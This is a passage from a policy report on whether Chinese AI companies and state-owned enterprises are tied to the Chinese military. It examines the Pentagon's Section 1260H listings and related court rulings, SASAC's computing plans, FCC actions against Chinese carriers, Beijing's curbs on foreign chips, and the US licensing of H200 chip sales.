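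The chosen companies were supposed to build platforms that other firms and researchers could use. Baidu was already developing driverless cars and Alibaba had a city-brain project in Hangzhou, so the ministry was partly endorsing existing businesses.

However, the 2017 plan also lists military-civil fusion in AI among its main tasks. Alibaba had an official role in that plan, which makes its claim that it is not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" harder to accept without qualification. Its own task was civilian, though, and the role doesn't show that it did anything for the army.

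Officials of China's internet regulator said in 2017 that they wanted to increase the "global influence" of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei and to win international support for China's approach to governing the internet, according to a letter from the office of Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican.

### How the companies reply

ByteDance has said that the state's 1% stake is tied to the licences its Chinese news and video services need, and does not affect its business outside China. That fits with the regulator's interest in content. The argument is close to Alibaba's point about ministries, that a company operating in China accepts the supervision that comes with it. The state bodies in the table are also different from the two that the Pentagon named when it listed Alibaba, though the word "indirectly" could cover a longer chain of ownership.

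The companies could add that Western governments use similar tools. In 2025 the US government took a golden share in US Steel, with a veto over decisions such as moving its headquarters, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy it. Few people would call US Steel a military company for that reason. But US Steel's managers can challenge Washington in an independent court, as Alibaba is doing in California. Alibaba would have much less chance of defeating a demand from China's security agencies in a Chinese court.

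## Whether the private companies are tied to the Chinese military

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all deny working for the Chinese army, but the Pentagon has put all three on its list of "Chinese military companies". The list is the closest the US has to an official finding on the question. Several companies have sued over their listings since 2021, and the court records show in some detail what evidence the Pentagon relies on.

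### What makes a "Chinese military company"

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify companies tied to the Chinese military in 1998, when the definition mainly covered companies the army owned or controlled. Congress has widened the definition several times, most recently in December 2024, according to *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia on a Chinese drug-research company.

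Under Section 1260H as it now stands, a company must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and must provide commercial services or make, produce or export something. It must also meet at least one of two conditions:

- A Chinese state body named in the law owns or controls the company, or the company has an affiliation with that body or acts on its behalf. The named bodies include the army, the police and the Ministry of State Security, but also SASAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the agency that oversees weapons research.
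- The Pentagon identifies the company as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Grounds for this include knowingly taking state aid that is connected with military planning, having an affiliation with the industry ministry or the army, operating in a military-civil fusion zone, and holding a licence to make military goods.

Congress defined an affiliation as a "close formal or informal association". A company with close ties to the industry ministry could meet both conditions without having sold anything to the army.

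### What a listing does

The Pentagon's ban on contracts with listed companies began on 30 June 2026. From June 2027, it will also bar contractors from supplying certain products that include a listed company's goods or services, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has a similar contracting ban, and the Department of Energy must withhold some grants and loans. The Pentagon also cannot hire a contractor whose lobbyist represents a listed company.

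Holland & Knight (2026) points out that a listing, though not an export ban, may expose companies that deal with Alibaba to more risk under the export rules on military end users. A listing also makes the government more likely to add Alibaba to a separate list that restricts American investors, and Alibaba's biggest shareholders include American banks and fund managers.

A listing can do considerable commercial damage, as it did to WuXi AppTec. Many customers asked about the listing within ten days of its publication. Over the following weeks, some customers paused or cancelled projects, and one supplier suspended shipments. WuXi earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue in the United States. Alibaba earns most of its money in China, so it has less to lose in this way.

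### The list of June 2026

The Pentagon posted the list on 13 February 2026 and withdrew it about an hour later. According to DLA Piper (2026), the version it released on 8 June was almost identical, except that it still included two Chinese memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, which the February version had dropped. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which the Federal Register published on 10 June, names 80 companies and 108 of their subsidiaries, or 188 in all. The previous list had 134 entries, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). Press reports give different totals for the new list because some count only the main companies.

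Since the 2024 amendment the Pentagon has had to publish a reason for each listing. These are the reasons it gave in June for the companies most relevant to AI, with BYD for comparison:

| Company | First listed | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January 2025 | Indirect affiliation with the army |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; fusion contributor through affiliation with the industry ministry |
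| Baidu | June 2026 | The same as for Alibaba |
| BYD | June 2026 | Affiliation with SASAC and the industry ministry; fusion contributor through the ministry and a military-civil fusion zone |
| ByteDance | Not on the list | None |

Of the four listed companies, only Tencent is accused of a link to the army itself. Across the whole list, the published reasons mention the army, the police or a security service for 28 of the 80 companies. The other 52 are listed because of links to civilian ministries, SASAC or the defence-industry agency, or because of a state award or subsidy.

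That doesn't make the 52 harmless. One is AVIC, the state-owned group that builds China's fighter jets, and the Pentagon needed only its ownership by SASAC to list it. But Baidu carries the same label, and readers who see only the label are likely to assume that the Pentagon made the same kind of finding about both companies. Supporters of the list encourage this assumption. FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) describes the listed companies as supporting Beijing's fusion programme, and quotes John Moolenaar calling the designations a warning to American businesses.

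### The evidence on Alibaba

The Pentagon's published case against Alibaba is two sentences long. One alleges an association with SASAC, the Chinese agency that oversees state-owned companies, and the other an association with the industry ministry. Alibaba disputes both. Neither sentence includes details of the alleged association, so nobody outside the government can check either claim.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had alleged, in a White House memo that drew on declassified intelligence, that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. They also alleged that it gave the Chinese authorities and the army access to customer data, including payment records, and that its employees had passed on knowledge of undisclosed software flaws. The newspaper said it couldn't verify the claims. Alibaba called them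 false and suggested that whoever leaked the memo wanted to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China.

If true, the allegations would show that Alibaba is tied to the Chinese military, because they concern things it did for the army, while the SASAC and ministry grounds concern only its associations. But the government has not published the intelligence, and when the Pentagon listed Alibaba seven months after the report, it did not mention the army.

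There are several possible explanations. The allegations may be in the classified version of the list, which the Pentagon sends Congress along with the public one. Officials may have wanted to keep the intelligence out of a lawsuit, or may have thought it too weak to use. The listing may also have already been under way. In October 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, told Congress that several more companies belonged on the list, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was one of them. The Commerce Department licensed chip sales to Alibaba after the memo became public, so at least part of the government was not acting as though the allegations were proven.

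### What a judge decides

Most challenges to a listing rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The judge asks whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious" and whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence" for its findings. Substantial evidence means only evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough, so a judge can uphold a finding they think is wrong. Courts defer even more to the government on national security.

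A judge can consider only the reasons the Pentagon gave when it decided to list a company, so government lawyers cannot later defend a weak listing with better reasons.

The Pentagon can win such a case by showing that its reading of the evidence was a possible one and that the company fits a definition Congress made very wide, so a win doesn't mean the judge found that the company works for the army. The Pentagon can also lose because it reasoned badly, even if the company does have military ties.

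### Xiaomi and AMEC

The smartphone maker Xiaomi won the first important case in March 2021, under an older version of the law. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and on a state award to its founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received. The judge found this evidence insufficient and blocked the listing. The Pentagon dropped it two months later.

AMEC, which makes equipment for chip factories, sued in August 2024. The Pentagon removed it from its list of Chinese military companies that December, before any judge had ruled. The removal is therefore weak evidence of how strong the Pentagon's case was, although the Pentagon may have doubted that its evidence would hold up in court.

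The Pentagon did better in court for some years after the Xiaomi case. In June 2026, WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had successfully defended its use of Section 1260H under the Administrative Procedure Act. But in August the Pentagon lost three cases, at least in part, in less than two weeks.

### WuXi AppTec

WuXi's case is the most useful for judging the Alibaba and Tencent listings, because the Pentagon's one-sentence public reason can be compared with the internal report behind it. The Pentagon said publicly that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi, and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with the army and the defence-industry agency. Chief Judge James Boasberg found that the Pentagon had misread the sources for its report on all three points.

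The report stated that AVIC held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. Its source was a web post, in which 5.32% was the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi stock. By WuXi's calculation, the fund owned about $200,000 of the company's shares, or roughly 0.001% of the total.

The link to the defence-industry agency came from a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The report described WuXi as running studies with universities that the agency supervises. The table lists WuXi or a subsidiary only as an outside laboratory. Drug companies, many of them American or European, had applied for most of the approvals. The University of Michigan had applied for approval of a study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities. Boasberg observed that by the Pentagon's logic, Michigan might be a Chinese military company too.

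The evidence for a link to the army was a single row in the same table. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk had applied to run a study at the army's General Hospital, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories.

On 7 August 2026 Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues. He said he had not found WuXi free of security concerns, and that the Pentagon could list it again for reasons the evidence supported.

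In the Federal Register, the Pentagon had described that one row as an indirect affiliation with the army. Its entire published case against Tencent is also an indirect affiliation with the army. The evidence on Tencent may be far stronger, but nobody outside the government can tell from the notice. Tencent has denied being a military supplier.

Boasberg also doubted that the law covers "indirect affiliation". Congress wrote "directly or indirectly" before the words on ownership and control, and he thought the phrase most naturally applied only to those. He didn't need to settle the question, so he left it open. If other judges adopt his reading, the Pentagon would lose its only published ground for listing Tencent, and its SASAC ground for Alibaba and Baidu, unless it could show a close association in the ordinary sense.

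### DJI

The drone maker DJI has been on the list since 2022. In September 2025 a district judge upheld its listing, although he agreed with the company that the evidence of Communist Party ownership was insufficient, according to DroneXL (2025). He thought that ownership under the law required some degree of control, not just a shareholding.

An appeals court partly reversed him on 14 August 2026. The opinion by Judge Bradley Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, illustrates how little evidence a finding needs. The Pentagon had concluded that DJI knowingly received state help through military planning efforts. Its main evidence was a news article reporting that China's economic planning commission had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that the status brought tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million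 to 15 million yuan (roughly $750,000 to $2.2 million).

DJI accepted that the commission is part of the military planning apparatus but said it had never received any of the money. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had, since the article described what such centres "enjoy" and DJI had a long record of collecting other subsidies. They dismissed the denial as a claim by DJI's lawyers. The court therefore upheld a finding that DJI probably got subsidies open to more than 1,600 companies.

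The Pentagon did worse in showing that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, which both sides agreed it also had to do. In the public version of its report, it had blacked out all of that section except the heading. The appeals court ruled that the district judge should not have filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers. He must now reconsider, and may read the classified version to do so.

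DJI stays on the list in the meantime. Even a ruling in its favor wouldn't undo its June 2026 listing, which rests on new grounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

### Hesai

Four days later, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held for the same court that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before putting it on the list. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, in January 2024. That October it withdrew the listing and immediately issued another with evidence that Hesai had not had a chance to answer.

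The government argued that companies would use a warning to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. The judges replied that the government had not explained how a publicly traded company already on the list would do this. But they left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects its procedure, and they did not consider whether the evidence was good enough.

DJI had made a similar complaint about fairness and lost because it used a different legal argument. Hesai relied on the fact that a listing automatically shuts a company out of government contracts. DJI argued that the listing had largely driven it out of its business, a hard claim to support for a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market.

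### What the rulings mean for Alibaba

Alibaba's one success in court so far concerns a restriction on lobbyists, not the evidence on whether it is tied to the Chinese military. After the listing, all of its more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew because clients with Pentagon contracts could not share a lobbyist with Alibaba, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*. Alibaba argued that the restriction violated its right to free speech. In July Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that suspended it for Alibaba while she considered the matter. The Pentagon accepted the pause but maintained that the ban was constitutional.

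On 26 October 2026 the court issued a preliminary injunction. It stops the Pentagon from refusing contracts to companies because they share a lobbyist with Alibaba or its American subsidiary, according to Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026). The ban still applies to the lobbyists of every other listed company. Alibaba remains on the list, and the court has not yet decided whether it belongs there.

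When that question comes up, the August rulings will help Alibaba in some ways. If the Pentagon must separately prove a contribution to the defence industry, as both sides assumed in DJI's case, an affiliation with the industry ministry would not be enough by itself, and the Pentagon has published no other reason for listing Alibaba. Alibaba could also cite the Hesai ruling, since it too complains that it never saw the basis for its listing. However, Alibaba sued in California, where courts don't have to follow an appeals court in Washington.

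Alibaba argues that the industry ministry also regulates foreign companies such as Tesla. Similar arguments have had mixed results in court. DJI asked why the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same state recognition. The appeals court answered that the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every similar company before listing one, so the argument will probably fail again as a complaint of unequal treatment. It could do better as an argument about what "affiliated" means. Boasberg used the University of Michigan as an example to show that a definition covering such remote links would be absurd.

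The law lets the Pentagon show classified evidence to a judge without the company present, though it didn't do this against WuXi. Even if the intelligence in the White House memo is accurate, the Pentagon can use it to defend the Alibaba listing only if it relied on that intelligence when it listed the company, and not just on the SASAC and ministry links.

### ByteDance and the TikTok ruling

ByteDance is not on the Pentagon's June 2026 list. This is weak evidence that it has no ties to the Chinese military, since the Pentagon does not claim to have examined and cleared the companies it leaves off. The main American ruling on ByteDance's ties to the Chinese state is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, which the Supreme Court decided on 17 January 2025.

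The case concerned a 2024 law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The justices had to decide whether the law violated the right to free speech. They did not have to decide whether ByteDance and TikTok were in fact "foreign adversary controlled", because Congress had named them as such in the law. They upheld the law without dissent because the government had a good reason for it that was unrelated to what people said on TikTok, which was to keep China from collecting data on some 170 million American users.

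The justices accepted that Chinese law can require ByteDance to help with intelligence work and hand over data. TikTok's lawyers argued that Beijing was unlikely to use the company in this way, but the court deferred to the government's informed judgement about the risk. It did not find that Beijing had ever taken American users' data from TikTok. The government also worried that Beijing might manipulate what Americans see, but had acknowledged in the lower court that it had no specific intelligence of this happening in the United States.

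The ruling therefore supports the claim that the Chinese state could compel ByteDance to meet its demands. Supporters of denying chips to Chinese companies make the same claim about all of them. The ruling doesn't address whether ByteDance works with the army, and the justices cautioned that their decision was narrow.

### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct evidence of military ties would be records of what the companies sell to the army. Chinese military units publish some of their tenders and contract awards, which can name the supplier, product and price. The product matters more than the number of contracts. A military hospital's purchase of ordinary office software from Tencent would give Washington little reason to worry, while a contract to adapt an Alibaba model for choosing targets would clearly be a military tie. Joint research with army institutes would also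 count if the company did the work and was not merely named in a table.

Such records can show a tie much more easily than they can rule one out. The army keeps its sensitive purchases secret, and a unit can buy cloud services through a reseller, whose name would appear on the contract instead. An outside audit of a company's cloud customers would be better evidence that the company has no tie, but Chinese secrecy laws might prevent one, and it might miss a hidden customer.

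The US government may already have some of the evidence. It could publish more of the intelligence behind the White House memo, or at least give the classified version to the court in California. It could also explain in more than a sentence why it thinks Tencent is affiliated with the Chinese army. WuXi saw the internal report on its listing only after it sued. If Alibaba's case goes the same way, the Pentagon will have to produce the record behind its two sentences about Alibaba, although the judge may be the only person outside the government who sees all of it.

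## State-owned enterprises as buyers and partners

A California court may have to decide how close Alibaba is to the Chinese state, but nobody disputes that the state controls China Mobile, whose parent company belongs to SASAC, the state's shareholding agency. The debate over selling to China Mobile is therefore about how it will use the product and whether the purchase would advance state plans that the US government wants to slow.

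### What the state asks of its companies

SASAC now oversees 100 central state-owned enterprises. At the end of August 2026, before the newest one joined, they held assets of 99.3 trillion yuan (nearly $15 trillion), according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs set priorities in push to sharpen core competitiveness* (2026). They earned 1.8 trillion yuan in profit in the first eight months of the year, and SASAC expects them to spend more than 1 trillion yuan on research and development in 2026.

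In September 2026 SASAC presented a plan for state-owned enterprises that runs to 2030. It gives them a larger role in making defence equipment, producing energy and building core infrastructure. It also requires them to raise the share of their output from "strategic emerging industries" by five percentage points and to lead the spread of AI through the economy.

To enforce the plan, SASAC set out 106 industry programmes, chose 80 measures of physical output to track, and built an information system to supervise them, according to Yicai's *央企“十五五”重头戏详解* (2026). In February SASAC's chairman urged the companies to "raise their political stance", as China Daily put it, and the commission called for more investment in computing power.

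The plan's largest figure is about 2 trillion yuan ($297 billion) of investment in 2026 in "six networks": water, electricity, computing, communications, underground pipes and logistics. The total therefore doesn't show how much will go to AI. The central enterprises have so far finished six computing clusters of about 10,000 Chinese-made AI chips each, according to Xinhua. China as a whole had 52 computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each at the end of September, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. State companies may also run some of the other centres.

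SASAC also runs an "AI+" programme for its companies. It has published about 100 model uses of AI in 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. The steelmaker China Baowu, for example, uses AI to manage a furnace from mixing the raw materials to removing the slag, and gains tens of millions of yuan a year as a result. China Telecom and China Mobile have trained their own large models, Xingchen and Jiutian, and companies in other industries have built more than 100 specialised models.

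Some of the uses are closer to security work. A subsidiary of the nuclear power company CGN built an AI system that helps customs officers screen luggage at Fuzhou airport. SDIC Intelligence, another state-owned company, has begun mass production of 1,000 robot guards, after placing the first 100 at sites such as industrial parks, campuses and docks. Yicai reports both projects as ordinary commercial successes, but the Pentagon lists SDIC Intelligence partly for its links to the police and security forces. An American supplier would probably worry much more about a chip at SDIC Intelligence than about the same chip in Baowu's steelworks, though both companies are state-owned and take part in the same programme.

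It can be hard to tell which of these uses a chip will serve, because China is linking its data centres into a national computing network. The network is meant to pool computing power and send work wherever there is capacity, as Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. She sees it partly as a response to US export controls, since China has to get more out of the chips it has. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia already does computing work for Beijing, including model training for ByteDance, DeepSeek and Baidu, according to Global Times. If a telecom operator connects its chips to such a network, it may know little about who uses them.

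### A new company for data

The government launched China National Data Group, the hundredth central enterprise, on 20 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. The company will develop and sell data services and supply high-quality datasets for training AI, according to Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026).

The National Data Group has 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) of registered capital. SASAC directly holds 20%, and the three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, hold 15% each. Two power-grid companies hold 12.5% each, and the city's development company holds the remaining 10% (Stokols, 2026, *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*). The group's chairman, Jian Qin, used to run China Unicom.

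Beijing has tried before to get organisations to exchange data, with poor results. A manager of the first data exchange, which opened in Guizhou in 2015, predicted 10 billion yuan of trading, but by 2019 the exchange was handling about 5 million yuan a year. Stokols explains that private companies fear losing trade secrets or attracting regulators' attention, and can sell data to each other without an exchange. The new group may do better with data that the state already holds, and its shareholders in telecoms and electricity have a lot of it.

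The suspended affiliates rule, which has a 50% threshold, would not apply to the data group even if BIS put all three telecom operators on the Entity List. The operators' combined stake in the group is 45%, although the group is wholly state-owned.

### American restrictions on state companies

The headquarters test for advanced AI chips applies equally to China Mobile and Tencent. The January 2026 rule's ban on military users would shut out a weapons maker such as Norinco. A telephone company that also serves government customers is harder to classify, because state ownership alone doesn't make it a military user.

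The Pentagon's Section 1260H list covers all the main state groups that matter for AI and defence. In its June 2026 notice, the Department of Defense gave these grounds:

| Group | Main business | Published grounds |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Telecoms and cloud | SASAC owns and controls it |
| China Telecom | Telecoms and cloud | SASAC owns and controls it |
| China Unicom | Telecoms and cloud | SASAC controls it |
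| CETC | Military and civilian electronics | SASAC owns and controls it; ties to the army, the industry ministry and the defence-industry agency |
| AVIC | Aircraft | SASAC owns and controls it; ties to the defence-industry agency |
| CASIC | Missiles and space | SASAC owns and controls it; ties to the army and the defence-industry agency |
| Norinco | Weapons and vehicles | SASAC owns and controls it; ties to the army and the defence-industry agency |

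The Pentagon gives no military reason in the notice for listing the three telecom operators, since SASAC's ownership or control is enough. The entries therefore don't show that Tencent, with its alleged army link, is more of a military company than China Mobile. They include only the grounds the Pentagon chose to rely on, and it had no need to look further with a state-owned company.

The Pentagon also names subsidiaries. China Telecom's entry includes its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud, and CETC's includes three research institutes, including the 14th Institute, which develops radar. Of the 65 names the Pentagon added in June, 48 were subsidiaries of groups already on the list, according to WilmerHale. Naming subsidiaries makes it easier for a contractor to recognise a listed group under an unfamiliar name, but doesn't stop the contractor from exporting to that group.

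The Entity List restricts exports, and BIS has used it mainly against particular parts of the state sector. In August 2018 it listed research institutes belonging to CASIC and CETC, including CETC's 14th. It added several CGN group companies in 2019 and the oil company CNOOC in January 2021. These listings cover even ordinary American electronics and software.

When BIS lists institutes one at a time, an order it blocks at one can move to another in the same group, which can share its staff, suppliers and parent. The affiliates rule would not solve this, because a sister institute is not a subsidiary.

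### The telecom operators in the United States

China's state carriers also do business in the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, has been pushing them out since 2019. That year it voted 5–0 to refuse China Mobile permission to operate. Commissioner Brendan Carr cited reports that China Telecom had redirected American internet traffic through China, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC votes 5-0 to block China Mobile interconnect application*. The FCC revoked permission for China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2022, as the FCC recounts in its April 2026 proposal. The FCC also revoked China Unicom's permission in 2022.

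In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China found that the three companies still provided networking and cloud services in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Wants More FCC Oversight of Chinese Firms* (2026). The FCC's earlier decisions covered telephone and similar services, which carriers need its permission to provide, but did not cover much of the companies' other business.

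The April proposal would go much further. According to TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech*, it could stop the three operators from running data centres in the United States, and the FCC is considering whether to bar American carriers from connecting their networks with the operators' networks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026) describes this ban as extending to the operators' data centres and network gateways.

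This matters for AI chips because the export rules do little to restrict chips that stay in the United States. Banning the three carriers from running data centres there would prevent them from using such chips in their own US facilities.

On 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the FCC voted to cut the three carriers' direct access to American phone numbers, as part of a campaign against illegal automated calls. China's commerce ministry called the decision malicious and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Beijing Condemns FCC Order Cutting Chinese Telecoms From US Phone Numbers* (2026).

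### What Beijing forbids its own buyers

In the summer of 2025, while Washington was deciding which chips it would sell, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the wording was strongest on government or national-security work by state enterprises or private companies. The guidance therefore depended on how the chips would be used as well as on who owned the company.

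A stricter order that autumn required new data centres receiving any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025), which relays a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the order. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would consider projects further along case by case. One data centre project in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips stopped before construction began.

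The order applies to data centres with state funding, so it reaches far beyond state-owned enterprises. Reuters found more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most large ones in China have received some of it. A private operator that accepted a local government subsidy would be covered, but a state-owned company that paid for a site entirely from its own revenue might not be, unless regulators count its money as the state's. Beijing never published the order's text, so it is hard to know how regulators treat such cases.

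The order already covered the H200 when President Trump approved its sale in December 2025. According to The Business Times, Beijing has since planned a five-year data-centre programme worth 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion), with at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, coming from local suppliers such as Huawei. That would leave at most 20%, or 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), open to foreign companies.

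Nvidia may not get much of the 20%, which could go on memory, networking equipment or other parts. If the 2025 order applies to these sites, none of it can go on American AI chips. Morgan Stanley, an American bank, expects China to make 70% of the AI chips it uses by the end of the decade, up from 42% in 2025. Private companies would then buy most of the remaining foreign chips, though Beijing has also put pressure on them, with more exceptions.

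### Alibaba's chips in a China Unicom data centre

Beijing's rules have brought Alibaba business as a chip supplier. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a $390 million data centre that China Unicom was building in Xining, in the western province of Qinghai. The centre had nearly 23,000 Chinese AI chips installed, about 72% of them from Alibaba's T-Head, according to The Standard's *China spotlights major data center project using domestic chips*. Several smaller Chinese chip makers supplied the rest.

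TrendForce reports that Alibaba's order was for 1,024 servers holding 16,384 T-Head chips, with a combined capacity of 1,945 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The whole site had reached 3,579 petaflops, so Alibaba supplied 72% of the chips but only about 54% of the computing power.

The American H200 chip performs about 0.99 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. If the Chinese figures use the same measure, as is usual, all 16,384 of Alibaba's chips equal fewer than 2,000 H200s. Washington has approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, which would provide about 38 times as much computing power as China Unicom's order. These are peak speeds, and memory and the links between chips also affect how fast a cluster trains a model, but those factors could not close a gap this large.

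China Unicom's site is due to grow to 20,000 petaflops. Alibaba has since made a similar arrangement with another state operator, China Telecom. In April 2026 the two companies launched a data centre in Shaoguan, in southern China, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, and they expect to expand it to 100,000 chips (Quartz, 2026). China Telecom owns and operates the data centre, according to Capital Brief's *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips*.

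Through these deals, the operators get computing power that meets Beijing's rules, and Alibaba gets large, dependable customers for a chip that would struggle to compete with Nvidia's in an open market. But the deals weaken the distinction between private companies and the state, on which Alibaba's defence partly depends.

The Pentagon has cited relationships of this kind in Alibaba's lawsuit over being classified as a Chinese military affiliate. In public records that give more detail than its two-sentence notice, it points to Alibaba's partnership with China Mobile to build data centres and to Qianxun, a joint venture with Norinco that provides precise satellite positioning, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026). Alibaba gave up its 50% share of Qianxun in 2018, though its executives allegedly still control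 a large stake.

The Norinco venture is more serious than the sale of computing power to a phone company, because Norinco makes weapons and precise positioning has clear military uses. The sale is weak evidence of a military tie, since almost any large Chinese supplier has state-owned customers, as do many American companies that operate in China. But the sale does show that Alibaba has a commercial interest in helping the state carry out its computing plans.

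### What a seller to Alibaba would need to know

The Xining data centre doesn't use American AI chips, so it raises no licensing problem by itself. But it shows why Nvidia would have to ask, before selling H200s to Alibaba, whether Alibaba would use them to serve China Unicom. Alibaba could do so in at least two ways, by installing the chips in China Unicom's building or by renting China Unicom time on chips in its own building.

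If Alibaba installed H200s in a data centre like the one in Shaoguan, China Telecom would decide who used them, and Alibaba might be unable to monitor that use. The export licence would name Alibaba as the buyer, so transferring the chips to another company would need new approval. Nvidia would want to know where the chips would be installed, who holds the administrator's passwords, and whether any contract lets China Telecom take them over.

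Renting leaves the chips with Alibaba, but China Unicom sells cloud services itself. It might use the rented capacity for its own customer-service software or resell it to a city government, a hospital or an army unit. To screen its customers properly, as the January rule requires, Alibaba would have to learn who China Unicom's customers are, and China Unicom would have to tell a private supplier about government work that may be confidential. If China Unicom also linked the capacity to the national computing network, it might not know who was using it.

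A careful seller would ask Alibaba which state-owned companies use its cloud, which of them resell computing power, and what its contracts let it see. It could also ask Alibaba to keep H200s out of any service that an operator resells. Alibaba would lose some sales, but it can check this restriction from its own systems, which it can't do with a promise from China Unicom about the people who use Unicom's cloud.

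None of these checks would stop H200s from helping China Unicom indirectly. By the peak figures above, one H200 matches about eight of the T-Head chips in Xining. If Alibaba moved its own training to H200s, it could sell more T-Head chips to state operators without sending them anything American. The H200s would increase those sales only if T-Head can't make enough chips for both Alibaba and its customers.

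### Where both governments refuse

Supporters of licensed sales can argue that an American ban on selling AI chips to China's state-funded data centres changes little while Beijing forbids those data centres to buy them. On this view, Washington gets the result it wants without giving anything up, and should focus on buyers who are still in the market. Supporters could add that Beijing's order makes sales to private companies somewhat safer, because it steers the state's own projects towards Huawei and T-Head.

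Supporters of denial have good reasons not to rely on Beijing's order. Beijing wants to build up its chip industry and depend less on American suppliers, not to keep computing power from its own army. If an important military project needed Nvidia chips, officials could presumably make an exception, and outsiders would not know because the text is secret. A state enterprise can also rent American chips from a private cloud that took no state money, or perhaps from a data centre abroad. The 2025 order, as Reuters described it, covers the chips that a data centre installs, not computing power that a state company rents elsewhere.

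The order is also limited to AI chips. CETC's radar institutes buy laboratory instruments, design software and ordinary components as well. The Entity List keeps them from getting American versions of these, whatever Beijing decides about Nvidia, so the US restrictions clearly have an effect beyond that of the Chinese order.

A US ban on selling AI chips to Chinese state-owned companies would do little while Beijing's order against buying them remains in place, but it would matter a great deal if Beijing dropped the order. Nvidia would lose few sales in the meantime, since these customers are already barred from buying. Those who favour selling could accept such a ban for weapons makers and military institutes, which the January rule already excludes. They would resist one that covered every state-owned company, because it would also cut off Baowu's steelworks, and Beijing could use it to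 justify keeping American chips out for good.

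## Whether licences can separate safe buyers from risky ones

Licensing works only if officials can tell a buyer that will run a shopping site on the chips from one that will pass them to the army. Outsiders can now partly judge how well BIS did this from the licensing records that Brian Mast published on 19 November 2026. *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) describes the release as the most detailed disclosure made under the Export Control Reform Act up to that point.

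### What BIS approved

Between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell a little over 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies. BIS approved 879,868 of them (about 26%) across 21 applications, AP reported. All were Nvidia's H200 or AMD's comparable MI325X. The table combines figures from Eastland and Ford with Hindustan Times (2026) figures for ByteDance and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

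| Buyer | Chips approved | Supplier | On the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000, AMD 75,000 | Since January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000, AMD 75,000 | No |
| DiDi | 99,780 | Nvidia 24,780, AMD 75,000 | No |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Nvidia | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Nvidia | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Nvidia | Since June 2026 |
| All others | 358,088 | Nvidia and AMD | |

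BIS probably capped each buyer at 75,000 chips from each supplier, since that number keeps recurring. Such a cap would explain how Tencent got 150,000 chips when Reuters had reported a limit of 75,000 per company. Tencent applied for Nvidia chips under its own name and for AMD chips through a subsidiary, Orient Power Holdings. ByteDance also used a subsidiary for its AMD order.

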